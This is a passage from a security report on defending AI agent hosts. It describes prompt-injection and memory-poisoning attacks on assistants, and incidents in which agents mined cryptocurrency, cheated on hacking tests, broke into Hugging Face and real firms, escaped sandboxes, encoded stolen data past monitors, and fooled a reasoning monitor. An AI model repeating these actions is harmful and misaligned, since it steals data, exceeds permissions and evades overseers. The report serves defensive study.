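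The request carrying the data came from OpenAI's servers and never passed through the user's computer or the company's network, so a strict outbound allowlist at the company would not have blocked it. A simple version of the attack worked in about half of Radware's attempts, and a refined version worked considerably more often.

Customers could not stop the attack, which Radware calls "impossible to prevent" because it requires no click, but OpenAI could by changing the service. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025).

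SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* reports that the repair stopped ChatGPT from adding private data to a link it was given, but Radware found a way to get the data out without altering any link. Radware reported this in September 2025, and OpenAI released another fix on 16 December. Until then, customers had to rely on OpenAI because none of their own network products could stop the attack.

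The same division of responsibility applies to other hosted assistants. eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* advised customers to monitor the assistant's activity and review what it can open in SharePoint, Exchange and Teams. Those are settings and records in Microsoft's services. Microsoft likewise says security on managed platforms depends mainly on what identities may do, which services the agent connects to and where data may go.

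Some agents are almost as hard to monitor on a customer's own computer. Companies asked Anthropic why their host security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork. Cowork runs in a virtual machine that isolates it from the rest of the computer, and this isolation also keeps the security software out. The software can detect the virtual machine as a process but not the programs running inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterward, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company that isolates its own agents this way should put a sensor inside the virtual machine, or accept that a sensor outside it will miss most of what happens.

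### False entries in memory

Radware's ZombieAgent research also included an attack that lasts beyond one conversation. A user shares a file with ChatGPT, and instructions in the file make it save new rules in its long-term memory. Whenever the user sends a message, ChatGPT then reads an email from the attacker and follows the instructions in it. The attacker can change these instructions by sending a new email, without tricking the user into sharing another file.

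On a self-hosted agent, the false entry would be a small change that the agent's own account makes to a text file. The agent saves legitimate notes the same way, which is why a file-integrity tool like AIDE produced so many false alarms in Chen and colleagues' test. The change causes no network traffic, so the segmentation product and the firewall record nothing. When the agent acts on the entry weeks later, the page or file it came from may no longer exist.

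Attackers can plant such entries reliably under test conditions. Chu cites MINJA, an attack which planted false memories through queries alone in 98.2% of attempts. That figure doesn't measure any harm that followed. Chu also found that no benchmark in the survey tests attacks that carry over from one session to another, so buyers have no common test for comparing products marketed as detecting them.

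An attack can also do harm by biasing an assistant's advice. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, written to influence what AI assistants remember and recommend. In Microsoft's hypothetical example, a finance director asks an assistant to compare cloud providers and gets a strong recommendation for the provider that planted the prompt. The damage is a bad purchase that a person makes after reading the answer, so no data leaves the company, no files go missing, and a firewall has nothing to block.

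### Damage done with valid permissions

A stolen key also works from the attacker's own computer. If it opens an outside service, such as the agent's mailbox or storage, the attacker connects directly to the provider without passing through any of the company's three products, and only the provider's log records the connection. If the key opens a service behind the company's firewall, such as the agent's control port, the firewall can still block the attacker's address.

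Microsoft warns that without strong monitoring and logging, this activity often looks like legitimate automation, because the attacker uses valid credentials and standard APIs. The attacker may also use the access to authorise a new app on the account. Microsoft lists such approvals among the ways attackers keep control, and rebuilding the host doesn't remove them.

An agent can also misuse its own access on its own machine. Suppose the owner asks it to delete duplicate invoices and it deletes the originals. If it uses a shell command, the host sensor can record the command and may raise an alert about many deletions at once. If it sends the request to the invoice database, the sensor can record only the connection. The segmentation rules permit that connection, and the firewall isn't on the route. The Meta director's agent likewise deleted her emails by sending requests to a service it was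 allowed to use.

Some unintended behaviour is easier to detect. Anthropic has seen its models break out of a sandbox to finish a task. A host sensor has a fair chance of reporting this, because a process that leaves its permitted area is unusual whatever the reason. Anthropic adds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions, including ones nobody thought to forbid. The deletion of the wrong invoices would not alert the sensor in this way, because the agent never has to leave its permitted area.

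Attackers can also abuse an agent's permission to spend money. Dehghantanha calls attacks that run up bills "Denial of Cash". One example is sending an agent into a loop of long answers. All the traffic goes to the approved model provider. A firewall that counts bytes might show an unusual rise, but the bill would show it too, perhaps sooner.

Misuse of the cloud management interface combines several of these difficulties. When a steered agent tells the provider to copy a database's disk, the data stays inside the provider's storage system, so no large transfer crosses the company's firewall. The firewall allows the request if the provider's management addresses are on its allowlist. If the agent uses the provider's command-line tool, a host sensor can record the action from the command line. If the agent calls the interface from a script, the sensor may record only that a script ran and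 connected to the provider.

An agent with broad enough permissions could use the interface to change a security group, loosen a managed firewall's rules, or switch off a detector such as GuardDuty. Each product would then work as configured.

### The AEGIS experiment

A sensor on the agent host records at least part of any attack that runs through the host, but it has no standard for judging what it records. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried to provide one by writing down in advance what each agent's task requires. Their system, AEGIS, is meant for supercomputer clusters shared by many research groups. It targets what they call the hijacked authorised agent, which has valid credentials and can leak data inside encrypted requests to its own model.

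AEGIS works in four steps.

1. Before a job starts, it gets a profile that lists the files, network destinations and tools the agent may use, and how much data it may move. A user can write the profile, adapt a template or have a language model draft it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number, so that an attacker can't substitute a looser one.
2. A sensor on each machine uses eBPF to record file access, the number of bytes read and written, network connections and program starts. It sends a signed summary every second.
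3. A central program compares the summaries with the profiles. It also compares agents with one another. If one agent writes a file and another reads it shortly afterward, the program raises an alert about a possible hidden channel.
4. AEGIS responds according to severity. It can slow the job down, remove its access to shared files or suspend it. In the worst cases it ends the job and revokes the credentials.

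Li and colleagues scripted four attacks. The first placed instructions in a shared data file, and the second left them in a temporary folder on a machine that two users' jobs shared. The third used a compromised tool. In the fourth, two agents cooperated, with one leaving data for the other to send out. They then ran AEGIS and four better-known kinds of defence on the same records of these attacks.

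| Defence | Attacks caught | Explanation by Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network data-loss prevention, which looks for sensitive data in outgoing traffic | 2 of 4 | It can't judge encrypted traffic to approved services |
| File auditing | 2 of 4 | It records sensitive files but misses attacks visible only on the network |
| Strict sandboxing | 2 of 4 | It stops only attacks that cross a hard boundary |
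| Behaviour analytics for each agent | 0 of 4 | Each agent looks plausible when considered alone |
| AEGIS | 4 of 4 | It combines rules for the task, known attack patterns and comparison between agents |

The explanations are believable and match the pattern of the email case, but the scores are weak evidence. The researchers wrote the four attacks themselves, and the rival defences were versions that ran in the researchers' own test software. Even if the attacks had been a random sample of those a cluster might face, a defence with a true detection rate of only 47% would have about a 5% chance of catching all four (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Replaying the records more often wouldn't help, because each defence gives the same answer every time.

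Another of their tests shows how closely the detector fits the attacks. AEGIS has specialised checks for data volume, sensitive files, hidden channels and known injection patterns. When the researchers removed any one of these, AEGIS missed only the matching attack, and when they removed all four, it caught nothing. The injection-pattern check is off by default, and without it AEGIS caught three attacks, only one more than file auditing.

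The team also ran the attacks against the real sensor on one machine, three times each, and AEGIS detected every run. Detection took about half a second because each attack began halfway through a one-second reporting period. By then the attack had typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, which can be enough for a password or an API key, so AEGIS limits large thefts better than small ones.

It raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions. That is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7% per action. On a busy agent host, even a 1% rate would produce far more alerts than anyone will read.

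The experiment didn't compare AEGIS with a micro-segmentation product or a firewall with a strict outbound allowlist. On the real machine, AEGIS caught the temporary-folder attack through its network rules, so a strict allowlist might well have blocked it too. The experiment therefore doesn't show how AEGIS compares with the three products used together.

AEGIS would probably miss the email attack. The agent reads a database and uses a mail tool that are both on its list, and it sends less data than it does for an ordinary invoice. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the system is only as good as the profile and doesn't treat an action the profile allows as a violation. A tighter profile could limit the agent to the record of the customer who wrote in, but file paths and network addresses can't express that rule.

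### The attack classes side by side

In this table, "does not see" means the product records nothing that distinguishes the attack from permitted work. "Blocks" applies only under the condition given in the cell.

| Attack class | Host intrusion protection | Micro-segmentation | Cloud firewall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records in an email reply | Does not see: the agent makes its usual connections | Does not see: the agent needs the database | Does not see: the mail service is approved and the recipient wrote in first |
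| Leak through another approved service | May detect: an unusual program may make the upload | Does not see: the traffic goes to the internet, not to another workload | May detect: decryption can reveal the account, if the request names it |
| Skill made of instructions | May detect: the sensor can log the installation, but there is no malware to match | Blocks: only if the skill sends the agent to a workload that no rule permits | Blocks: only if the skill sends data to a destination off the allowlist |
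| False entry in memory | May detect: the sensor can record the file change, which resembles an ordinary note | Does not see: the change stays on the host | Does not see: the text arrives in permitted traffic |
| Stolen key used from another machine | Does not see: nothing runs on the agent host | Does not see: the connection starts outside the cloud estate | Blocks: only if the key opens a service behind the firewall |
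| Harmful but authorised action | May detect: a mass deletion from the shell is recognisable, but one inside a database is not | Does not see: the task needs the connection | Does not see: the destination is approved or internal |
| Misuse of the cloud management interface | May detect: a command-line tool reveals the action, but a script may not | Does not see: the request goes to the provider | Blocks: only if the request comes from the host and the interface is off the allowlist |
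| Attack on a vendor-hosted agent | Does not see: the customer has no host on which to install a sensor | Does not see: the agent runs outside the customer's estate | Does not see: the data leaves from the vendor's servers |

Vendors can fairly reply that a successful injection is only the start of an attack, and that their products limit what the attacker can do next. A test Anthropic ran on its own staff in February 2026 is good evidence for this. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a task that included sending AWS credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from its own user, so there was little reason for it to refuse. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would work in that situation, namely outbound filtering that blocks the transfer regardless of intent, and file restrictions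 that keep the credentials out of reach.

Rehberger, who showed how data can leave through an approved domain, still recommends outbound filtering. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, quotes Rehberger's August 2026 advice to run unattended agents in a container, virtual machine or sandbox, restrict their outbound traffic, monitor them and keep cloud credentials away from them. In the tests behind that advice, Claude Code's automatic approval system let the agent start a malicious program. In a few runs, Claude then detected the problem and tried to stop the program, but the approval system blocked the attempt.

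Such limits are still necessary with better models. An agent that answers public email lets strangers attack it as many times as they like. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

The reply is right that the layers limit how far an attack can spread. In the email case, segmentation keeps the attacker out of the payroll database, and the firewall blocks an upload to an unknown server. But the attacker can still get every customer record the agent is allowed to read, so the size of the loss depends mainly on how many records that is.

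## What have incidents and penetration tests shown about these layers?

A research team at Alibaba learned from a firewall alarm that an agent was misbehaving. The team was training ROME, an open-source agent model, by reinforcement learning, in which software rewards a model for completing practice tasks.

### An alarm from the firewall, an explanation from the agent logs

*Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper, describes two controls on network traffic. Each practice task had its own sandbox, where a small proxy enforced rules on outbound connections. Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall monitored traffic from the training servers.

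Early one morning the firewall flagged a burst of policy violations. Some looked like attempts to reach internal machines, and others like cryptocurrency mining. Staff reasonably first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured outbound rule or an intruder, since mining traffic looks much the same whoever started the miner.

The violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its training episode records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code, and the model's logs contained the tool calls that had led to the traffic. None of the tasks included instructions to generate it.

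The repetition made the match convincing. If such episodes took up 10% of the running time (an invented figure), a single alarm would have a one in ten chance of falling within one by accident, but five unrelated alarms would have a one in 100,000 chance of all doing so. Timestamps might not be enough on a busier system. ROME's sandbox software can run tens of thousands of environments at once, and at that scale some agent is always running code. The company would also have to record which sandbox opened each connection.

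The team's first warning came from the firewall, and without it they might not have searched the agent logs for this behaviour at all. They found the cause in those logs, and might otherwise have gone on looking for an intruder.

The activity was detected, but the firewall didn't stop all of it. In one case the agent opened and used a remote-access connection from a cloud server to an outside address. An outbound allowlist without that address would have blocked the connection. The agent also diverted some of the team's graphics processors to cryptocurrency mining.

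The team responded by creating training examples in which the agent avoids such actions. Its account is good evidence that a firewall can reveal this kind of behaviour, but it doesn't show how reliably or how quickly, because it omits the number of alarms and the response times.

### A weekend inside Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers, according to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

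Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were behind the intrusion. The disclosure describes how a malicious dataset ran code on a single processing worker, a machine that prepares datasets for display and search. The agents then took control of the underlying server, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. According to OpenAI's later technical report, they went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access on more than one cluster in less than 13 hours.

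They did much of this with valid credentials. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's longer report by the IT company noze, describes a shared account that had full administrator rights on several clusters because of a set-up error. The agents also found a key to the company's private network and used it to join as an ordinary device, which got them past the network protections around its source code. Rules about which machines may connect do little against an intruder who can join as a permitted one, so this case supports Anthropic's view that segmentation needs identity checks behind it. But the identity checks failed here too, because the shared account had far more rights than it needed.

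Hugging Face had monitoring on its running containers and a central system that collected security logs. According to noze, both produced signals during the attack, but the signals weren't rated severe enough and nobody connected them in time. According to the disclosure, the attack was eventually detected by a language model that triages security data, separating signals worth investigating from daily noise. Correlating several signals revealed the break-in. Presumably the model recognised the pattern only after the agents had been active for some time.

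By the two companies' timelines, nearly 58 hours passed between the agents' first extraction of data from a production worker, at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and their last recorded action, at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut network access. This agrees with the "roughly two and a half days" in Hugging Face's account, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face still contained the intrusion before OpenAI contacted it about the attack, according to SANS Institute's *SEC536*, a course on testing AI systems, which adds that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure.

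Elastic, a security vendor, has since matched each stage of the intrusion to detection rules in its own products, and claims that those rules already covered the behaviour involved. This is an after-the-fact comparison, not a test. More rules would not have solved the problem that Hugging Face described, because the company already had alerts and needed someone to treat them as urgent.

After the incident, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It also introduced stricter admission controls, the rules that determine which containers a cluster will start. Such rules can reject containers with full access to the underlying machine, like the ones the agents had started. The company blocked its containers from reaching the cloud's metadata service, from which the agents had obtained temporary credentials.

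### Reconstructing 17,000 events

After the intrusion, Hugging Face used analysis agents to review more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours, and the company estimates it would normally have taken days.

It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands in the logs. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. A company that plans to investigate incidents this way should test its chosen model on old attack logs beforehand.

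Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the longer report, reconstructs the attack from logs that the agents left on a code sandbox. About 4,900 of the roughly 17,600 recovered actions date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents got anything out of a production worker. The speed of the reconstruction shouldn't be credited entirely to Hugging Face's monitoring products, since many victims will never obtain the attacker's log.

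The logged data was also hard to read because the agents had encoded what they stole. They sent it through ordinary public services, whose good reputations would not set off an alarm. According to noze's summary, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered after working out the encoding.

### Three alerts at OpenAI

On OpenAI's side, outbound controls blocked a direct connection to the internet, but the agents then reached it through an internal package service they were allowed to use. The company had turned off the safeguards that its customers' agents have because it was measuring the models' hacking ability. OpenAI's report lists three alerts from around this time.

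| Date | Trigger | What responders found | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A port sweep, in which a machine tries many network ports, inside the research environment | Agents in a hacking test were exchanging messages through the package service and using it to reach other systems | Let the test continue |
| 5 July | A monitoring alert after the package service had failed late the previous day | Someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the service | Took it offline the same day, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
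| 19 July | Unusual identity-related API calls | The calls came from the same kind of hacking test | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert |

A monitoring tool raised the first alert when it detected the port sweep. Responders traced the sweep to the right test and found that the agents were using an internal service for something it was never meant to do. That misuse would have been a good reason to stop the run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to. Their advice was understandable, since port sweeps are normal in a hacking test, just as shell commands are normal on an agent host.

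OpenAI responded faster and more firmly on 5 July. It had a rebuilt service running within about five and a half hours of opening the incident, removed a shared credential from new workloads, and blocked the vulnerable functions it had found. However, the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand the importance of the agents' messages to one another, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The agents still had access to a complicated service in which they could look for other weaknesses.

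The report lists no alert between 5 and 19 July, so the whole break-in at Hugging Face took place without one. The alert on 19 July came from separate activity inside OpenAI's systems. Two days earlier, OpenAI had written to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected its data. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, nine days after the agents first got data out of a production worker, when it told Hugging Face about some credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

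The delay on 19 July also gave agents time to use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secret store, less than three hours after the alert. These secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring sensors. An agent host's owner should keep a sensor under a separate account, but this offers less protection if the agent can obtain that account's credentials from somewhere else.

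### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's repair plan restricts outbound access to a small set of approved destinations. It also bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet through other services, except for a controlled cache for workflows that need one. Those workloads must run in virtual machines, with one set of network restrictions at the sandbox and an independent set around the cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that remain reachable. New technical controls are meant to stop a workload from changing its own network boundary.

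The company is adding sensors to its hosts, along with tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate program has reason to touch. It will check even approved connections for intrusions, data theft and unusual volumes.

OpenAI is expanding its use of software that monitors models' written reasoning and tool calls. The change most relevant to the June decision is that the most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. In June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Pausing by default will interrupt some legitimate tests, so the rule depends on keeping false alarms rare.

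OpenAI states that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company made this assessment after learning what to look for. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated the agents' behaviour independently and without payment. According to Redwood Research, their work did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process or its planned fixes. The alert record therefore rests on OpenAI's account, which is most credible where it reflects badly on the company.

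### A boundary that nobody had checked

OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own hacking tests for anything similar, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026). In 141,006 test runs, it found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

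Claude's test instructions stated that it had no internet access, but the machines, which an outside partner called Irregular had set up, were connected to it. Anthropic attributes the mismatch to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Nothing was blocking the connection, so Claude did not need to break through a firewall.

In the first incident, Claude attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the second, it published a malicious package on PyPI. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's automatic security checks removed it. One of those systems was a security company's malware scanner, which leaked credentials that Claude then used. In the third, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application,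 but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Little besides PyPI's automatic checks seems to have reacted at the time. The earliest of these incidents was in April, about three months before Anthropic's search, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the search, identified the three incidents on the second and notified the organisations three days after that.

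A machine that should have no internet access is easy to monitor because every successful connection to an outside address is an error. Even a single one justifies an alert, so there are few false alarms. Scanning 9,000 targets would have produced thousands of these connections. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

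Before a run, a tester tries to contact an outside server from the test machine, once by name and once by numeric address, and confirms that both attempts fail. This simple check would probably have exposed Anthropic's problem within a minute. OpenAI's environment would have passed because it refused direct connections. To find a gap like OpenAI's, the tester also has to try reaching the outside server through each internal service the agent may use.

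An agent's own description of its surroundings can't replace this check. During the PyPI incident, Claude repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested several monitors on the incidents. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a new monitor designed to review the models' reasoning afterward would have missed the PyPI case because it accepted Claude's reasoning that nothing was real. Companies that plan to rely on such monitors, including OpenAI, could miss similar cases. The ROME team could trust its agent logs because they recorded tool calls that matched the firewall's timestamps. In Anthropic's case, a network log showing PyPI's real address would have contradicted what Claude had written.

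Checking the network boundary helps only when the agent is supposed to be cut off from the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where one of the same models also took unauthorised actions online after the institute had deliberately given it internet access for a test.

### Two commercial agent systems under test

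A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system, and it can reveal open routes before an agent or an attacker uses them. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests their team at IBM Research ran in 2025 on proprietary agent products. They wanted to see whether commercial products, with their stricter coding standards and formal reviews, avoid the weaknesses known from open-source agents.

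The first product was an assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub and proposes repairs. An outsider could submit a report containing instructions hidden from human readers, and the assistant would process those instructions when the owner asked it to look at the report. The second was a platform where customers build their own agents, and the testers acted as an ordinary customer. In both cases, the testers ran their own commands on the machines that hosted the agents.

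| | Bug-repair assistant | Agent-building platform |
|---|---|---|
| Privileges | The assistant could run only approved commands, but some of these could start other programs | Agents could run any Python code, with little filtering of their requests to the operating system |
| File access | Internal cloud storage with copies of other repositories that used the assistant | Certificates, details of internal services and data left over from earlier sessions |
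| Outbound access | The testers connected the container to their own server on the internet | The container had no outbound restrictions |

A strict outbound allowlist would have blocked the connection to the testers' server in the first case, and probably most connections to an unknown server in the second. It would not have protected the stored files. The assistant needed a copy of the repository it was repairing, but it could also reach copies of the others. Either a credential limited to one repository or separate storage for each job would have prevented that.

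None of the three products is designed to fix the leftover data on the second platform. One customer's agent might find files from another customer's session on its own disk, and it could read them without making a forbidden connection or running an unfamiliar program. The platform has to delete the storage between sessions.

The assistant's developers had written the list of approved commands and excluded options they considered dangerous. They also argued that an owner who asks the assistant to look at a bug report consents to everything it does, which makes little sense when the owner can't see the hidden instructions.

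Eykholt and colleagues also found that the developers had relied on their existing cloud infrastructure, including its logging and monitoring, because it had hosted other applications safely. But those applications had fixed functions, unlike an agent. A company moving an agent onto an established platform should therefore review the existing rules first, particularly any that leave outbound traffic open because no earlier program misused it.

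The testers' work was easier than an attacker's because they had the assistant's source code and a diagram of its infrastructure, and attacked a copy outside the production environment. They believe a determined outsider could have worked out similar information, and they did not need inside knowledge to manipulate the assistant's proposed repairs. Two products are too few to estimate how common such weaknesses are, and both may have changed since 2025.

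### The cases that nobody detected

Every incident here became public because someone noticed it, so the record can't show how often these layers miss an attack. A firewall alarm alerted Alibaba's team, a triage system alerted Hugging Face, and OpenAI discovered its part in the break-in while investigating something else.

Anthropic's incidents are more informative because it searched test records instead of waiting for an alarm. The first search overlooked a set of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while preparing material for METR. Among them was a fourth incident, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others as serious.

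That search is about as thorough as such searches get, but it covers one company and relies on a model to recognise misbehaviour by similar models. It also doesn't provide a useful failure rate. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the total may include many runs on machines that were properly cut off. The owner of an agent host needs to know how often an agent with an open connection misuses it, and calculating that requires knowing how many of the machines had open connections.

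Attempts are much more common than published incidents. The UK AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested tried to cheat on its hacking tests, in 8 to 14 percent of cases, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The institute considers those figures minimums. Most cheating of this kind does no damage to outsiders, but attacking a system other than the intended target was among the most common forms.

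Selection bias can also make the products look worse than they are, because nobody writes an incident report when a firewall refuses a connection and the agent gives up. In most published cases, a control failed and another control, or a person, noticed afterward. The reports also leave out attacks that succeeded without being noticed, and we can't tell from them whether those outnumber the attacks that were quietly stopped.

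The organisations involved are also unusual in that they employ security staff, keep detailed logs and were willing to publish their mistakes. Someone running OpenClaw on a single rented machine may have no record that would reveal an intrusion. The penetration tests avoid part of this problem because testers look for weaknesses whether or not an alarm has gone off. However, IBM's team tests systems regularly and chose these two to write about.

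A company can get better numbers for its own hosts by staging harmless violations, because it then knows how many there were. It might use the agent's account to make 20 connections, at different times of the week, to a server that the company controls but the agent is forbidden to reach. It would then record which connections the firewall blocked, which raised an alert and how long a person took to act. The staff who answer the alerts should take part without knowing which alerts are staged. OpenAI's plan includes automated probes of its controls.

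## How should the layers be combined, and what must be added?

Staged violations give a company a miss rate for each product, and it is tempting to multiply the rates together. Suppose host intrusion protection misses 20% of attacks, micro-segmentation 30% and the cloud firewall 40% (invented figures). If an attack succeeds only when all three miss it, and the misses are unrelated, the share of attacks that pass is

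0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024, or 2.4%.

On an agent host the misses are related. Some attacks use only actions that every product permits, like the stranger's email that led a support agent to send out 40 customer records. If 30% of attacks are of this kind, all of them pass, along with 2.4% of the others:

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.024 = 0.317, or 31.7%.

Better versions of the same products would barely change the total. Halving all three miss rates lowers it to 30.2%, while adding a control that catches half of the permitted-action attacks, and no others, lowers it to 16.7%.

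The 30% is a guess, but there is some evidence that different defences miss the same ordinary-looking requests. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that 61 of 205 attack samples succeeded against ArkClaw, one of the variants. Attempts to gain privileges or move to other machines succeeded about 10% of the time, while requests that just explored the system succeeded 76% of the time. A host sensor's rules are also better at catching those attempts than at catching exploration, so an attack that gets past the agent's own defences is probably more likely than average to get past the sensor too.

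### Shared causes of failure

Products can also fail together because of how a company runs them. If one administrator account controls all three, and attackers obtain it in 2% of attacks, the original 2.4% becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.024, or 4.4%. A single cloud console carries a similar risk, because one session there can change all three products.

IMDA recommends keeping the kill switch, the outbound rules and the logging on a separate control system that the agent can't reach. That protects them from the agent, but not from someone who steals the administrator's password. Separate administrator accounts for the three products would reduce that risk.

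One overly broad exception can also defeat two layers. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's package for running OpenClaw in a restricted sandbox, has a "Personal" setting that lets every program in the sandbox connect to any public or private address on ports 80 and 443, apart from a few special ranges. An owner might choose it to let the agent browse freely, but private addresses include the company's other machines, so the setting also opens a path to any internal website or web API that has no protection of its own. NVIDIA recommends the setting only for trusted personal work with trusted data.

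Counting layers doesn't reveal shared causes like these. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes seven layers for agents that manage Kubernetes clusters and assigns at least two to each of ten threats. In one example, an attacker writes a log line telling any agent that reads it to scale a shop's checkout service down to zero copies. A gateway that checks the agent's tool calls blocks the request. If the gateway is misconfigured, the cluster's own API blocks it, because a separate rule there forbids agents from scaling anything to zero.

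Those two controls run in different places, so a single mistake is unlikely to disable both. The rest of the scheme has less redundancy. The gateway is one of the controls against nine of the ten threats, so a flaw in it would weaken most of the scheme at once. When a rogue agent impersonates a trusted one, the only other layer is a supporting network rule. Podala Narasimha reports no measured attack success and leaves the experiments to future work, so the framework is useful as a checklist but provides no miss rates to multiply across layers.

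### A deployment order for one agent host

The first steps below take little effort and break little. Steps that require knowledge of the agent's behaviour come later, once the owner has had time to observe it.

1. Put the agent on its own machine, under its own accounts. This limits the cost of every later mistake. Microsoft advises treating OpenClaw as untrusted code with persistent credentials and giving it only non-sensitive data.
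2. Close the inbound ports. This takes minutes and rarely interrupts anything, and until the owner does it, anyone on the internet can try to connect.
3. Turn on the outbound allowlist in observation mode. A usable list takes a week or two of real work to compile, so the recording has to start early.
4. Write the internal rules. A new host has few dependencies, so the owner can block sensitive neighbours such as the payroll database immediately, without waiting for the outbound list.
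5. Install the host sensor. It records which program opened each connection, so the owner can tell whether a destination in the firewall's log came from the agent, a software updater or a skill's script.
6. Switch the outbound rules to enforcement, and then try some forbidden actions. IMDA recommends such negative tests because a setting elsewhere in the system can leave a rule without effect.
7. Add an automatic response and rehearse it. It comes last because it acts on alerts, and the owner now has some idea of how many are false.

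Until the sixth step, the agent can still send data almost anywhere on the internet, so it should use only test data and keys that give access to nothing important.

Owners can easily forget to leave observation mode. OpenShell, the software that enforces NemoClaw's rules, refuses connections to unlisted destinations from the start, but its rules about individual requests begin in "audit" mode. In that mode, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, the proxy logs a violation but still forwards the request. NVIDIA recommends using audit mode to learn the traffic, then switching to enforcement. Until the customer switches, the proxy will log forbidden deletions without blocking them.

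Microsoft's restriction to non-sensitive data is sound, but it rules out much of what people want from an agent, including sorting invoices and answering customers. Microsoft accepts this and concludes that not deploying OpenClaw may be the right decision for most environments. Its table of controls lists mainly Microsoft products and gives no test results, so a company that does deploy OpenClaw still has to measure how well those controls work on its own host.

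### A hardened network without responders

A test by the UK AI Security Institute illustrates the risk of stopping before the seventh step. Its December 2026 report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, describes attacks by two OpenAI models on a simulated company network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated endpoint protection, and the institute had not planted a way in.

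The models started on a machine with network access but no login credentials, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

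A steered agent on a well-prepared host would start from a similar position, with some network access and no passwords for neighbouring machines. But the test was easier than it should have been. An error in the router's settings let the models forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The institute had also disabled the models' safeguards, and one group of Windows protections was off for technical reasons. The test network had no internet connection, so the test could not assess outbound filtering.

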